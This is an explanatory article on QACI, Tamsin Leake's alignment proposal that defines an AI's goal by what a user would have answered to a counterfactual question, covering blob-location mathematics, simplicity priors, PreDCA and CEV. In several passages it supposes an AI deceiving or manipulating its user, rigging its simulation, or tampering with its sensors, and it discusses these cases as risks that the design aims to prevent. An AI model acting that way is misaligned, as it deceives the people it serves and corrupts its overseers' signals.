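# Question-Answer Counterfactual Intervals (QACI): Defining an AI's Goal by What a Person Would Have Answered

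## What QACI proposes and the ideas behind it

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI, pronounced "quashy") is a proposal for giving an AI a goal that its makers do not have to write out themselves. A computer produces a large file of random data. A person, the user, looks at the file and later writes a file in reply. The AI starts only after that, and its goal depends on what the user would have written if the first file had contained a question, such as what the AI should aim at. The interval is the time between the two files, and "counterfactual" refers to the question, which the user never actually received. The whole goal is a mathematical expression, so it contains no words or concepts for the AI to interpret.

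QACI is a proposal in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people would want them to. Tamsin Leake published the first version in October 2022 and later developed the mathematics with Julia Persson at Orthogonal, a research organisation Leake founded. QACI addresses what goal to give a very capable AI. Building an AI that reliably pursues a given goal is a separate problem, and Leake (2023) argues in *An Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* for working on each problem while assuming the other has a solution. The case for QACI rests on argument and unfinished mathematics, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on it.

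### Cindy and the gigabyte of noise

Leake explains the scheme through a story about a user called Cindy, who must know from the start how it works. She runs a first program, which collects noise from her webcam and perhaps other sources and turns it into one gigabyte of random data. A string of bits used as a marker in this way is called a blob, and this one is the question blob. The computer stores it and also shows it to her in a text editor, where it is unreadable. She spends some time with it (a day, in Leake's first version) and writes an answer. Then she starts a second program, which launches an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.

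The AI's goal depends on what Cindy would have written that day if the random gigabyte had instead been a text of the same length, with the rest of the world unchanged. This text, a counterfactual question, consists of the 36-character sentence "what should the utility function be?" followed by 999,999,964 spaces. The imagined Cindy reads it, thinks, and writes a piece of mathematics where the real answer stood. The AI's goal is to maximise the function to which that mathematics evaluates. Leake writes QACI(*q*) for the reply Cindy would have given to a text *q*. Her reply may itself contain an expression of this form, so one imagined day can call for another, and most of the deliberation in the story happens through such calls.

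Cindy has to know about the plan in advance. The imagined Cindy opens her file expecting noise and finds a sentence in English. A webcam will not produce such a file by accident in the lifetime of the universe, so she can conclude that her answer is the one that counts and start working on it. A user who had not heard of the plan might think the equipment had malfunctioned.

One reader of the story objected that a single question and answer could teach an AI very little about a human brain, and that random data was especially unsuited to this. Leake replied that the AI uses the data to identify which thing in the universe Cindy is, not to learn what she is like. Once it has identified her, it can learn about her in any way, such as by asking her questions or scanning her brain. The question blob marks the place and time at which to make the imagined change, and the answer marks the place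 and time at which to read the result.

The file is large and random so that it can serve as a unique coordinate. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000 possible files, and two independent random processes will in practice never produce the same one. A name or a photograph would be a much worse coordinate, because many people are called Cindy, and an AI would have to decide what counts as being the person in a picture. Randomness doesn't protect against deliberate copies, which are a harder problem.

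The order of events also matters, because both files exist before the AI does. If the AI's goal depended on what Cindy will say tomorrow, the AI could gain by deceiving or manipulating her. It cannot do this to the Cindy of a day that has already passed. Leake makes an exception for "weird acausal stuff", meaning influence that runs through prediction and simulation instead of ordinary cause and effect. The AI also doesn't have to simulate Cindy in full. It can start with rough guesses about her reply and spend more computing power where more precision would help. Rigging the simulation would only give it a wrong estimate of its goal, so an AI that really pursues the goal as written has no motive to do so. This argument depends heavily on the AI pursuing the goal as written, which QACI assumes.

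### Utility, simplicity and counterfactuals

A utility function gives a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility considers each action *a* open to it, multiplies the utility of every outcome *w* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · U(*w*), summed over all outcomes *w*

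It then takes the action with the highest sum. This can go wrong because the formula puts no limits on what U rewards. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI that people have trained to make humans smile and that ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, an outcome that scores very well on its own utility function. Any list of human values written today might contain a similar gap, and a strong optimiser is good at finding gaps.

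The description length of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Description length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference stays below a fixed bound. A simplicity prior turns these lengths into weights that favour short descriptions. In the most common version, an object with description length ℓ gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Such priors are a standard way to compare hypotheses before seeing any evidence. QACI needs one because its mathematics ranges over a great many possible universes and the many ways a piece of data might be present in each.

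A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if Cindy had left at eight, she would have caught the train." The claim has a definite meaning only if we specify what changes and what stays the same, including whether Cindy also skips breakfast. In QACI, the content of the question blob changes, and the rest of the world is supposed to stay as close to the original as possible. A critic worried that counterfactuals are under-defined in general, and that QACI would have to rely on increasingly strange ones as the number of imagined days grows. Leake answered that a formula may define the wrong counterfactual but cannot leave it undefined. This is correct, but the remaining danger is that the formula describes something other than Cindy reading a question, and the critic was asking about that danger too.

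Finally, pointing at someone who can judge values is different from stating the values. A person who cannot say what makes a good novel may still be able to name a reader whose judgement she trusts. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* offers a comparison with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined even though nobody can compute it. An AI's makers could likewise define its goal without knowing what it was, and the AI could act on its best estimate. In the dialogue, Leake says that the mathematics of QACI describes the world only to point at the humans who will decide how to score the AI's actions.

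### Earlier ways of pointing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, and refers readers to chapter 13 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Others were already crediting him with the name in 2012. Proposals of this type differ in whose judgement they rely on and in what they count as idealised conditions.

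The best-known of them is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky described in a 2004 essay. Suppose that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Other cases require changing more about Fred. If he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say what code a benevolent AI should run, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible Freds would finish that education with different answers. The essay proposes that an AI carry out this kind of extrapolation for all of humankind and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky describes the target, in what he calls poetic terms, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", with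 further conditions, including that we had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reserves the idea for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

Yudkowsky did not specify how to extrapolate a person's volition. In his description, an AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces an account of Fred's volition. He acknowledged this gap, remarking that one could attach the label "volition-extrapolating" to a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves. He also wanted the AI to be able to fail safely. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

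Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to fill the gap eight years later. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the scheme as combining a mathematical model of a single human brain with an imagined environment where this brain has powerful resources and spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever function the brain arrives at.

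This makes Yudkowsky's "something complicated" definite by defining it as the result of a person thinking for a very long time under conditions that somebody has written down. Critics can therefore object to specific details. Christiano later conceded a basic worry that a critic had raised at the time: an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason usefully about such an abstract definition. He also thought it was a smaller drawback that the definition refers to hypothetical people very unlike any who exist.

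QACI keeps the long imagined reflection but specifies the person differently. Its mathematics contains a model of the universe and a marker for one place in it. That model already includes Cindy's brain and the room around her, so nobody has to supply a model of her brain in advance. Each imagined stretch of thinking also lasts only a day or so and takes place at Cindy's own desk, which keeps the imagined Cindy closer to the real one than centuries in an invented environment would. She may not stay as close over a long chain of such days. QACI is narrower than Yudkowsky's proposal because it extrapolates one user instead of humankind, but Leake suggested extensions from the start, such as sending question blobs to many people who could then work on the problem together.

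### PreDCA and the choice of bitstrings

Leake names PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) as the inspiration for QACI. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposed it in 2022. PreDCA builds on her infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that hold beliefs about the whole universe, including themselves, and about which programs the universe is running.

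Under PreDCA, an AI searches its model of the universe for agents that caused it to exist. Kosoy counts an agent *H* as a precursor of the AI *G* if *H* could have acted in a way that would have kept *G* from existing. Cindy would qualify, since she could have left the second program alone. The AI discards every hypothesis about the universe in which some precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, on the grounds that such a hypothesis probably describes a hostile simulation. It then picks out the humans among the precursors in the remaining hypotheses, infers their utility functions and pursues some aggregate of those functions.

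To infer a utility function from behaviour, Kosoy compares the agent with chance. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Let *p*(U) be the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well by the utility function U as the policy that the agent really follows. If *p*(U) is tiny, the agent is remarkably good at achieving U, and this counts as evidence that U is what it is after. With ℓ(U) for the description length of U, the probability that the agent has this utility function is

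Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−ℓ(U)) / *p*(U)

The numerator is again the simplicity prior. Without it, a table would count as highly intelligent, because nothing is better at being exactly that table. But a utility function that rewards this has to contain a complete description of the table, and the prior gives the function less weight for every bit of that description.

One reader doubted that the penalty is always large enough. Suppose that a person's policy settles *n* yes-or-no choices and that random policies are spread evenly over all the possibilities. One utility function gives 1 to anyone who acts exactly as this person's brain would and 0 to everyone else. Only one policy in 2^*n* satisfies it, so *p* = 2^(−*n*). Writing the function down takes a copy of the brain, say *b* bits, so its weight is 2^(*n*−*b*), which grows without limit as *n* grows. Real people pursue their values imperfectly, so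 the function that states what the person actually cares about gains less from each choice, and for large enough *n* the useless function outweighs it. The reader was unsure whether the case is realistic, and a different distribution over random policies might avoid it. Leake looked elsewhere because it is hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture the part of the user's mind whose utility function we would like the AI to have, and the example illustrates that difficulty.

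Leake chose to search for bitstrings because agents are difficult to define. PreDCA also needs a further test to tell human agents from others, and Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for one, since it would require knowledge from outside computer science. A file has a definite length and definite contents. Given a rule for reading bits off a physical object, the object either holds the file or does not. The formula for locating the blob handles the choice of that rule. This stage requires no theory of agency and no account of which features of Cindy make her human.

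The drawback of QACI is that it delivers less than PreDCA would. PreDCA, if it worked, would give the AI a utility function directly, inferred from what people already are. QACI gives it a written answer, so success depends on whether Cindy can work out what to write, over however many imagined days. Leake saw the two as compatible and mentioned a highly refined version of PreDCA as one thing the answer might contain. Both designs also define the user at a moment before the AI exists, which is the most important feature for preventing manipulation.

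### The main posts in order

Leake and Persson developed QACI in public, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong and on Orthogonal's website, and the idea changed over time.

- October 2022, by Leake: the first proposal. It describes the interval and several ways to use it. In one of them a sequence of answers settles the AI's utility function once and for all, and in another the AI consults such a sequence for each decision.
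- December 2022, by Leake: *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an early attempt at the mathematics. Here the AI makes a single decision, which is enough because the decision can be to run the AI again with different inputs. Leake also suggests that the past user could settle which decision theory the AI should follow, so that its designers need not.
- February 2023, by Leake: the story of Cindy, written because many readers had found the proposal hard to follow.
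- April 2023, by Leake: *Orthogonal*, the announcement of the organisation, with QACI as its foremost research agenda.
- June 2023, by Leake, with thanks to Persson and to a colleague who writes as mesaoptimizer: the dialogue, in which characters from an anime series build up the mathematics from the top down and give the reasons for each piece.
- June 2023, by Leake and Persson: *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, which builds the same mathematics from the bottom up. The two authors believed that it had most of the critical details filled in. They still recommended the story of Cindy as an introduction, with the warning that it was no longer entirely up to date.

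## Finding a piece of data in a mathematical model of the world

QACI's definition of what Cindy would have written must first specify where her file is in a mathematical model of the world. The definition cannot refer to Cindy, her desk or her computer, because the model contains only complete states of possible universes, written as long strings of bits. It therefore needs a general rule that determines whether such a state contains a given file and what the state would look like with another file in its place. Leake and Persson call the object that does this a blob location.

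A reply on Orthogonal's behalf, under the post *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, compares this task with building an AI that maximises diamonds. The makers of that AI would need a definition of "diamond" that still worked if physics differed from what they had assumed. The reply argues that data with a causal link to a human is an easier target. We can state a rule for reading bits in any kind of universe, and *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* starts with a very simple one.

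### Four cells in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A complete state of this universe is the list of its live cells. Leake calls this a world-state and writes it as ω.

To express that ω contains a blob *b*, the first attempt in the dialogue collects all the programs that output *b* when given ω. They must be programs that halt on every input, because the mathematics later uses their length and running time, and abstract functions have neither. The collection includes sensible programs that read certain cells and useless ones that ignore the grid because *b* is written into their code. Leake therefore weights each program by its simplicity and uses the total weight to measure how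 strongly ω contains *b*.

This finds the blob but gives no way to replace it. Leake solves this by having the decoder, a program *f*, return both the blob and a remainder τ, a string of any length that stores the rest of the world-state.

*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ)

A second program *g*, the encoder, takes a blob and a remainder and builds a world-state from them. In the example below, 1 is a live cell, 0 is a dead one, and all cells outside the picture are dead.

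```
real world-state          after the replacement
1 0 1 1 0 0 0             0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 1 1             0 0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0 0 1 1             0 0 0 0 0 1 1
```

The decoder reads the first four cells of the top row and gets 1011. Its remainder lists the other live cells, which form the square on the right. Given 0000 and this remainder, the encoder restores the square and leaves the four cells dead. Running the decoder on the new grid gives 0000 and the same remainder.

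An acceptable pair of programs has to pass this round-trip test for every possible replacement *b′*:

*f*(*g*(*b′*, τ)) = (*b′*, τ) for all *b′* of the same length as *b*

The example has 16 possible replacements, and Cindy's gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000. Each replacement must be the same length as the original data because the encoder overwrites existing bits, which is also why the question in Cindy's story ends in nearly a billion spaces.

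Once the decoder has fixed τ, only the blob can vary. The pair of programs therefore defines an insertion function:

γ(*b′*) = *g*(*b′*, τ)

The function γ takes a replacement blob and returns the complete world-state that contains it, so γ(0000) is the grid on the right. The rest of the mathematics uses *f*, *g* and τ only through γ.

A character in the dialogue asks whether the round-trip test is circular, since it only checks the two programs against each other. Leake's stand-in replies that it partly is, and that it may leave the programs too much freedom. For example, a decoder could read the same four cells and return an empty remainder, while its encoder writes the four new bits onto an otherwise dead grid. This pair passes the test for all sixteen replacements, and both programs are simpler than the ones above, but every replacement erases the square.

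Even γ(1011) fails to restore the square in this case. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* relies on γ returning the real world-state when given the original blob, but the conditions guarantee this only for decoders that lose no information. An early draft in the dialogue required *g*(*b*, τ) = ω, which would have excluded the wasteful pair. Leake dropped that requirement when extending the test to other blobs. The final formula therefore has to give such pairs very little weight.

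### The weight of a location

Leake and Persson write their weights in a notation they call constrained mass. It sums an expression over all combinations of variable values that meet certain conditions, multiplying each term by the weights of those values. In their example, *x* is 1, 2 or 3, with weights 1/10, 2/10 and 3/10, and a function is either the minimum or the maximum, with weight 1/2 each. The condition is that *x* is odd, and the expression is the function applied to *x* and 2. The four remaining combinations contribute 1/20, 6/20, 2/20 and 9/20, which add up to 9/10.

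The formula for locating a blob has the same structure. As an ordinary sum, the weight of an insertion function γ is

Loc(α, δ, *b*, ξ)(γ) = Σ K(*f*, *g* | ξ) · δ(ω) · 2^(−*n*) · SimilarPasts(ω, *g*(*b′*, τ)) / [R(*g*, (*b′*, τ)) + R(*f*, *g*(*b′*, τ))]

Here α is the initial state of a universe, and δ is a weighting over its world-states that favours those soon after some starting point. The blob *b* has *n* bits, and ξ is shared information about how to find things. The sum covers every pair *f*, *g* that passes the round-trip test and produces γ, along with the nearest world-states ω in which *f* finds *b* and all 2^*n* replacements *b′*. In the dialogue, Leake treats each factor as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and multiplication as a version of "and", so one tiny factor makes the whole product tiny.

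K(*f*, *g* | ξ) measures the combined simplicity of the two programs. K is a simplicity prior that gives every object positive mass, with a total of 1. Leake and Persson suggest building it from a universal computer. Each input of ℓ bits that leaves the object on the computer's tape after *t* steps contributes 1/(2^ℓ · (*t* + 1))², before a final rescaling. Each extra input bit therefore divides the contribution by four, rather than by two as in the usual simplicity prior, and slower computations contribute less.

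The two programs get a joint weight because they share much of their information, since both have to specify which cells hold the blob. Suppose that this takes 1,000 bits in a realistic universe and that each program needs another 200 bits of its own. A joint weight counts the shared 1,000 bits once, for a total of 1,400 bits, instead of the 2,400 that two separate weights would count. Joint weighting therefore favours pairs that read and write in the same place by the same method.

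For each decoder, the formula keeps only the world-state with the most mass under δ(ω) among those in which the decoder reads *b*, or several if they tie. If δ favours early world-states, this should select the first moment at which the file exists. Leake wanted to prevent a later AI from changing which location the formula selects by filling the future with copies of the file, though the restriction may not stop every forgery.

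The formula's notation leaves the order of these operations unclear, because it lists τ among the variables of the sum. If we fix τ first and then look for the nearest world-state, we compare each world-state only with others that have the same remainder. A decoder that loses no information gives every matching world-state a different remainder, so each would be the only candidate for its value of τ, and the restriction would exclude nothing. Leake and Persson explain in the text that τ is whatever the decoder returns on the original world-state. We therefore have to find the nearest world-state first and then read τ from it.

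SimilarPasts compares the real world-state with the altered one and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much of their past they share. The factor 2^(−*n*) turns the sum over replacements into an average. This average penalizes the encoder that wipes out the square, since a universe containing only four cells would normally have a different history. If that pair of programs is ten bits shorter than the ordinary pair, it starts with a 1,024-fold advantage under the usual prior, so its average similarity must be more than 1,024 times lower for the ordinary pair to outweigh it. This does not settle whether shared pasts pick out the counterfactual we want.

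The Game of Life is no longer a good example here, because a fixed starting grid has exactly one history, and a grid with different cells in the top row normally never occurs in it. Of the sixteen replacements, only the unchanged 1011 then shares any past with the real world-state. The factor makes more sense in a universe with many possible futures, where another branch can contain the altered file. A separate post on the location problem, *QACI*, suggests that if the question comes from quantum randomness, inserting a counterfactual might mean finding the timeline in which the random string came out differently. It also suggests that people could experiment with locating blobs to some extent.

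R counts the steps a program takes. The formula adds the time the encoder needs to build the altered world-state to the time the decoder needs to read it, and divides the pair's weight by the sum. This penalty is mild, since a pair that runs a million times longer has its weight divided by a million, about the same reduction as for 20 extra bits under the usual prior. The length of τ is not penalised directly, because a location is no less plausible when the universe contains a lot of other material. A long τ does take time to process, but even 10^100 steps reduce the weight only about as much as 330 extra bits. The penalty also favours the wasteful encoder, which can write a file into an empty universe much faster than an ordinary encoder can rebuild a full one, so the comparison of pasts has to offset this advantage too.

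The weights of all the insertion functions usually add up to much less than 1. K spreads a total mass of 1 over all pairs of programs, but most pairs fail to find the blob or fail the round-trip test. The selected world-states have only part of the mass of δ, and the altered world-states share only part of their past with the selected ones. Each program also takes at least one step, so the formula divides by 2 or more and the total cannot exceed one half.

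Leake and Persson do not rescale the total to 1, because they use it to measure how much of the blob's presence the formula has found. If the weights add up to 2^(−10,000) in one hypothetical universe and to 2^(−10,020) in another, the first universe counts about a million times as much in any later calculation that includes this location, even if the calculation makes no other use of γ.

### Paying for the method once

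QACI has to locate the question blob, the answer and two observation blobs, which are large bodies of data that help to identify our world. All four might be stored in the same computer's memory. If each search needed its own description of how to read computer memory from the physics of a universe, the formula would penalize the same information four times. It would also do nothing to favor using the same method in all four searches.

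The shared information ξ solves both problems. In Leake and Persson's example, it might describe how to extract the contents of one particular laptop's memory, so that each search only has to specify a date and a memory range. K(*f*, *g* | ξ) is the simplicity of ξ, *f* and *g* taken as a single object, rescaled so that the masses for a fixed ξ add up to 1. Since K is meant to count repeated information only once, *f* and *g* can use anything in ξ with almost no added complexity.

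Suppose, for illustration, that the method takes 9,000 bits and a date with a memory range takes 1,000. Four independent searches would take 40,000 bits. With ξ, the method is counted only once, so the total is 9,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 13,000 bits, and the usual prior gives this combination of locations 2^27,000 times as much weight. A hypothesis that finds the question in Cindy's laptop and the answer in the leaves of a tree outside benefits much less, because it needs two methods. Leake added ξ to make the formula more likely to find the answer in a similar way to the question.

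The formula also weights ξ by simplicity, so a gigabyte stored there lowers the weight as much as a gigabyte stored in a decoder. One character in the dialogue proposes letting ξ draw freely on the observation blobs instead. Leake's stand-in rejects the idea because the decoders could then return the observations as constants without finding them in any world.

### Why the file has to be long

Four bits are too few to identify one location. A random grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, half of them alive, has 997,000 horizontal runs of four cells, and about 62,000 of these match 1011. Each match gives a decoder that differs from the others only in its address. A random gigabyte almost certainly has no accidental copies, even if there are 2^10,000 places where one could occur.

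The length of the file also protects against programs that supply the data themselves. The simplest such program contains Cindy's one-gigabyte file in its code and returns it for any input. It fails the round-trip test because it would still return her file after the encoder had written different data.

A small change to the encoder and decoder lets them pass the test on cells that don't hold the file. If four cells read 0000, a decoder that flips the first, third and fourth bits after reading them outputs 1011. If the encoder flips the same three bits before writing, the decoder recovers every replacement correctly. With the right pattern of flips, or mask, any stretch of cells can be decoded as any blob of the same length. Every large universe would then count as containing Cindy's file in a vast number of places.

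Only the simplicity weight prevents this. The mask needs as many bits as the blob, so it costs four bits in the example and about 8 billion bits for a random gigabyte. A decoder that really reads the file from a computer needs only an address and a decoding rule. Assume that these take 10,000 bits; the true figure could be a thousand times larger without changing the result. Under the usual prior the two decoders have these weights:

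- reading the file from the computer's memory: 2^(−10,000)
- reading other data through a mask: about 2^(−8,000,000,000)

The first is heavier by a factor of about 2^7,999,990,000. The many places where a mask could be used make little difference, because each needs its own address as well as its own mask. The version of K that Leake and Persson suggest divides the weight by four for each bit, which makes the gap even wider.

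In the dialogue, Leake names information-theoretic guarantees as an advantage of searching for bitstrings, and one such guarantee is easy to derive. If we fix a world-state and then choose an *n*-bit blob at random, each decoder has a 2^(−*n*) probability of matching it, because each returns a single blob from that world-state. Since the weights of all decoders add up to 1, the expected total weight of those that match is also 2^(−*n*), regardless of how the decoders work.

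This guarantee requires real randomness. If Cindy's computer stretched a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte with a standard generator, the generator and seed would together be a short description of the file, which a program could use as a mask.

The comparison also takes the world-state as given, whereas the full formula weights the world-state by δ. Suppose that the file came from quantum noise and that every possible outcome exists in some branch of the universe. The branches with Cindy's file then hold only about 2^(−8,000,000,000) of the mass. δ(ω) therefore reduces the correct location's weight by roughly as much as K reduces a mask's, and a mask can use a more common branch.

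A deterministic universe with a simple initial state avoids this but has a different problem. A program can describe the file as the data at a certain address after a certain number of steps, and only its long running time counts against it. So the gap of 8 billion bits shows that reading the file from a world-state that contains it takes far fewer bits than supplying it from outside, but not that the formula as a whole gives more weight to the correct location than to others. Leake and Persson say only that they hope for a model in which the mass of our own world-state is not exponentially small.

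### The earlier carving functions

Leake had divided the world in a similar way six months earlier, in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. That post uses a "carver" function, which takes a world and a piece of data and returns a set of carvings. Each carving consists of a function that extracts the data, a string for everything else in the world, and a function that puts another piece of data in its place. One carving is used for the question and another for the answer. Their weight depends on the joint simplicity of their four functions, not on how complicated the rest of the world is.

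The extraction function became *f*, the rest of the world became τ, and the re-insertion function became *g*. A carving divides an entire world, which the sketch represents as a program that runs forever, while the later decoder divides a single moment. This change let Leake and Persson take time into account. Leake had warned that carvings could find question-and-answer processes anywhere, including in the future, where hostile intelligences might produce most of the simple ones. The remedy suggested in the sketch was to favour processes that causally precede the AI. The formula's preference for the nearest matching world-state is one attempt to do this.

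Leake also expected the answer carving to fail most of the time, because it has to fit the real answer in the real world and then work in a world with a different question. In that world, Cindy's program might have saved her reply at another address, so the old extraction function would return meaningless data. In December, Leake hoped the successful cases would outweigh this noise. The June version instead searches again for an answer in the altered world and uses ξ to keep the two searches similar. Because ξ is a separate object, any number of searches can share it, whereas the December sketch had to weigh all its functions together.

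The sketch weighted carvings by simplicity alone; the penalty for running time and the comparison of pasts came later. In December, Leake also doubted that carvings could work for replacements of any size and expected to need a large fixed length, which the later formula includes as *n*.

Another danger on the December list remains, which is Leake's fear that odd details of how Turing machines are encoded could dominate the results. K still depends on the choice of universal machine. This choice changes description lengths by a bounded amount, but that amount could easily exceed the 20 bits that separate a fast decoder from one a million times slower.

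## The model of the universe in which the search takes place

The location formula needs an initial state α and a weighting over the world-states that follow some starting point. Leake and Persson take both from a mathematical model in which every candidate universe runs from its first state onwards. QACI defines the AI's goal by the locations of Cindy's files in these universes, and the definition does not use anything the AI observes after its launch.

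### Describing the universe from outside

AI designers usually describe an agent's situation from the inside: the agent receives an input, chooses an output and receives another input. Goals stated in these terms are easy to corrupt. If we reward a cleaning robot for camera images of a tidy room, it can earn the reward by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. A character in the dialogue suggests a goal of this kind, in which the AI picks outputs that should make its later inputs look like a nice world. When Leake's stand-in asks what would happen if an AI succeeded at this, the character realises that the AI would tamper with its inputs.

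This is one part of a wider problem known as embedded agency: an AI belongs to the world it reasons about, and so do its sensors and its memory. Leake's answer, which comes from PreDCA, is to model the world from the top down. The mathematics describes a whole universe with the AI somewhere inside it and scores the actions available from that place. Its general form is

Score(*a*) = Σ Prior(*h*) · LooksLikeThisWorld(*h*) · HowGood(*a*, *h*), summed over all hypotheses *h*

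A hypothesis covers what exists and where in it the AI is. Leake points out that the first question can be reduced to the second. If we assume that one program runs every possible computation, then everything exists and only our place in it is uncertain. Hypotheses do not cover logical facts, such as the value of the sum. That value is fixed, just as 7 × 8 is, and the AI's uncertainty about it is part of its own reasoning.

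Putting a photograph in front of the camera has no effect on this score, because nothing the AI does to its sensors changes the prior or the files that existed before the launch. The files could still mislead the AI if another agent in a modelled universe had copied them. The approach also requires a model of physics broad enough to include our universe.

### The parts of the model

The model starts from a set of possible world-states and a distribution that gives each initial state α a prior weight. An initial state fixes both how a universe begins and the rules by which it develops, so a Game of Life universe and one with our physics have different initial states.

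A function then takes any world-state ω1 and spreads mass over the world-states in its future. Write Future(ω1, ω2) for the mass that ω2 receives. If ω1 is α itself, the masses add up to 1, and Leake and Persson call the result the universe that α gives rise to. The comparison of pasts in the location formula uses the same function:

SimilarPasts(ω2, ω2′) = Σ Future(α, ω1) · Future(ω1, ω2) · Future(ω1, ω2′), summed over all ω1

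An earlier world-state ω1 contributes a lot to the score if both ω2 and ω2′ have a large mass in its future. Only the ratios between scores are informative, because even a world-state compared with itself scores far below 1 when its ancestors had many possible futures.

All of this leaves the physics open, but *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sketches one concrete version, a universal quantum Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine has a tape of cells that hold 0 or 1, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state from a finite list. The tape, the head's position and the internal state together make up a world-state. A universal machine can run any program written on its tape. A quantum machine can also be in many world-states at once. Each has a number called an amplitude, whose squared size gives that world-state's share of the whole. Leake and Persson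 expect the world-states of a quantum universe to correspond to branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch.

If a quantum computer can compute our physics, some starting tape makes this machine do so. Nobody knows which one, so the prior gives every tape some weight. Each tape represents a binary number *N* and has a weight proportional to 1/(*N* + 1)². For example, a tape with 1s in cells 0, 2 and 3 has *N* = 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 and a weight proportional to 1/196. Each further cell roughly doubles *N*, which divides the weight by about four, so the rule acts as a simplicity prior over universes. A starting program that fills 1,000 cells has a weight of about 2^(−2,000).

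### How much each moment counts

A prior over programs gives each program a weight, but it doesn't determine how much each moment within a program counts. In a forum comment, Leake imagines a Game of Life that grows forever and contains a copy of Leake at infinitely many places. The program's weight is fixed, but it doesn't determine which copy Leake should expect to be. The copies can't split that weight equally, because infinitely many equal positive shares add up to infinity.

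Leake calls the quantity to be shared out "realityfluid". In the dialogue, it measures how a fixed amount of realness, typically one unit, is spread over everything that exists. It adds up like a probability, but it is supposed to describe what is real and how much it matters, rather than what we believe. The simplest way to share it out is to divide the universal program into steps that each take the same amount of computation, and give later steps less.

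One character suggests halving the amount at each step, which gives step *n* a share of 1/2^*n*. Leake prefers 1/*n*², rescaled so that the total is 1. The two rules soon diverge:

| Step | Quadratic weight, before rescaling | Halving at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | about 1/1,000 |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | about 10^(−30) |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | about 10^(−301) |

Leake holds that an exponentially small share should count as not existing, and cites Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. On this view, polynomial computation counts as doing something, while exponential computation is like conjuring a result out of nothing. If our present moment comes at step 10^120, the quadratic rule divides its weight by 10^240, equivalent to about 800 extra bits of description, or the length of a 100-character message. Halving the weight at each step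 would add 10^120 bits, far more than all the files in QACI contain, so the age of a universe would outweigh all other evidence about it.

This is a good argument against halving, but it doesn't favor the square over other exponents. When another character asks why the exponent isn't 1.01 or 37, Leake's stand-in concedes that both would work, but says that one has to pick something and that 2 is a natural and simple choice. These exponents give very different weights. With an exponent of 1.01, about a tenth of all realityfluid lies beyond step 10^100, compared with less than one part in 10^100 for the square. With an exponent of 37, a program that reaches our world in a tenth of the steps another takes counts 10^37 times as much, instead of 100 times.

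The exponent also affects the search for a file. For each decoder, the location formula keeps the matching world-state with the most mass, which Leake describes as the closest in time. If all candidates have the same amplitude, any decreasing discount selects the earliest. Otherwise, under the quadratic rule, a candidate ten times as far ahead is still selected if its share of the quantum state is more than 100 times as large. The formula therefore only approximately selects the closest match in time, and how good the approximation is depends on the exponent, which Leake picked for its simplicity.

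Someone proposed weighting each step by how simple its number is to describe. Leake replied that the inverse square felt more natural and avoided using the simplicity prior twice. The inverse square also varies more smoothly, whereas weighting by simplicity would give step 10^100 far more weight than its neighbours because that number has a very short description.

### Why the machine is a quantum one

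Since late steps count for less, the weight of a universe depends on how quickly the machine can compute it. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem. BPP is the class of problems that a classical computer with random numbers can solve efficiently with a small chance of error, and BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. According to *a complexity theoretic argument for many worlds*, it is generally accepted but unproven that some problems in BQP are not in BPP. If so, a classical machine might need exponentially many steps to compute a quantum universe like ours, and the steps that contain us would come so late that they would have almost no weight. Leake chose a quantum machine to avoid this.

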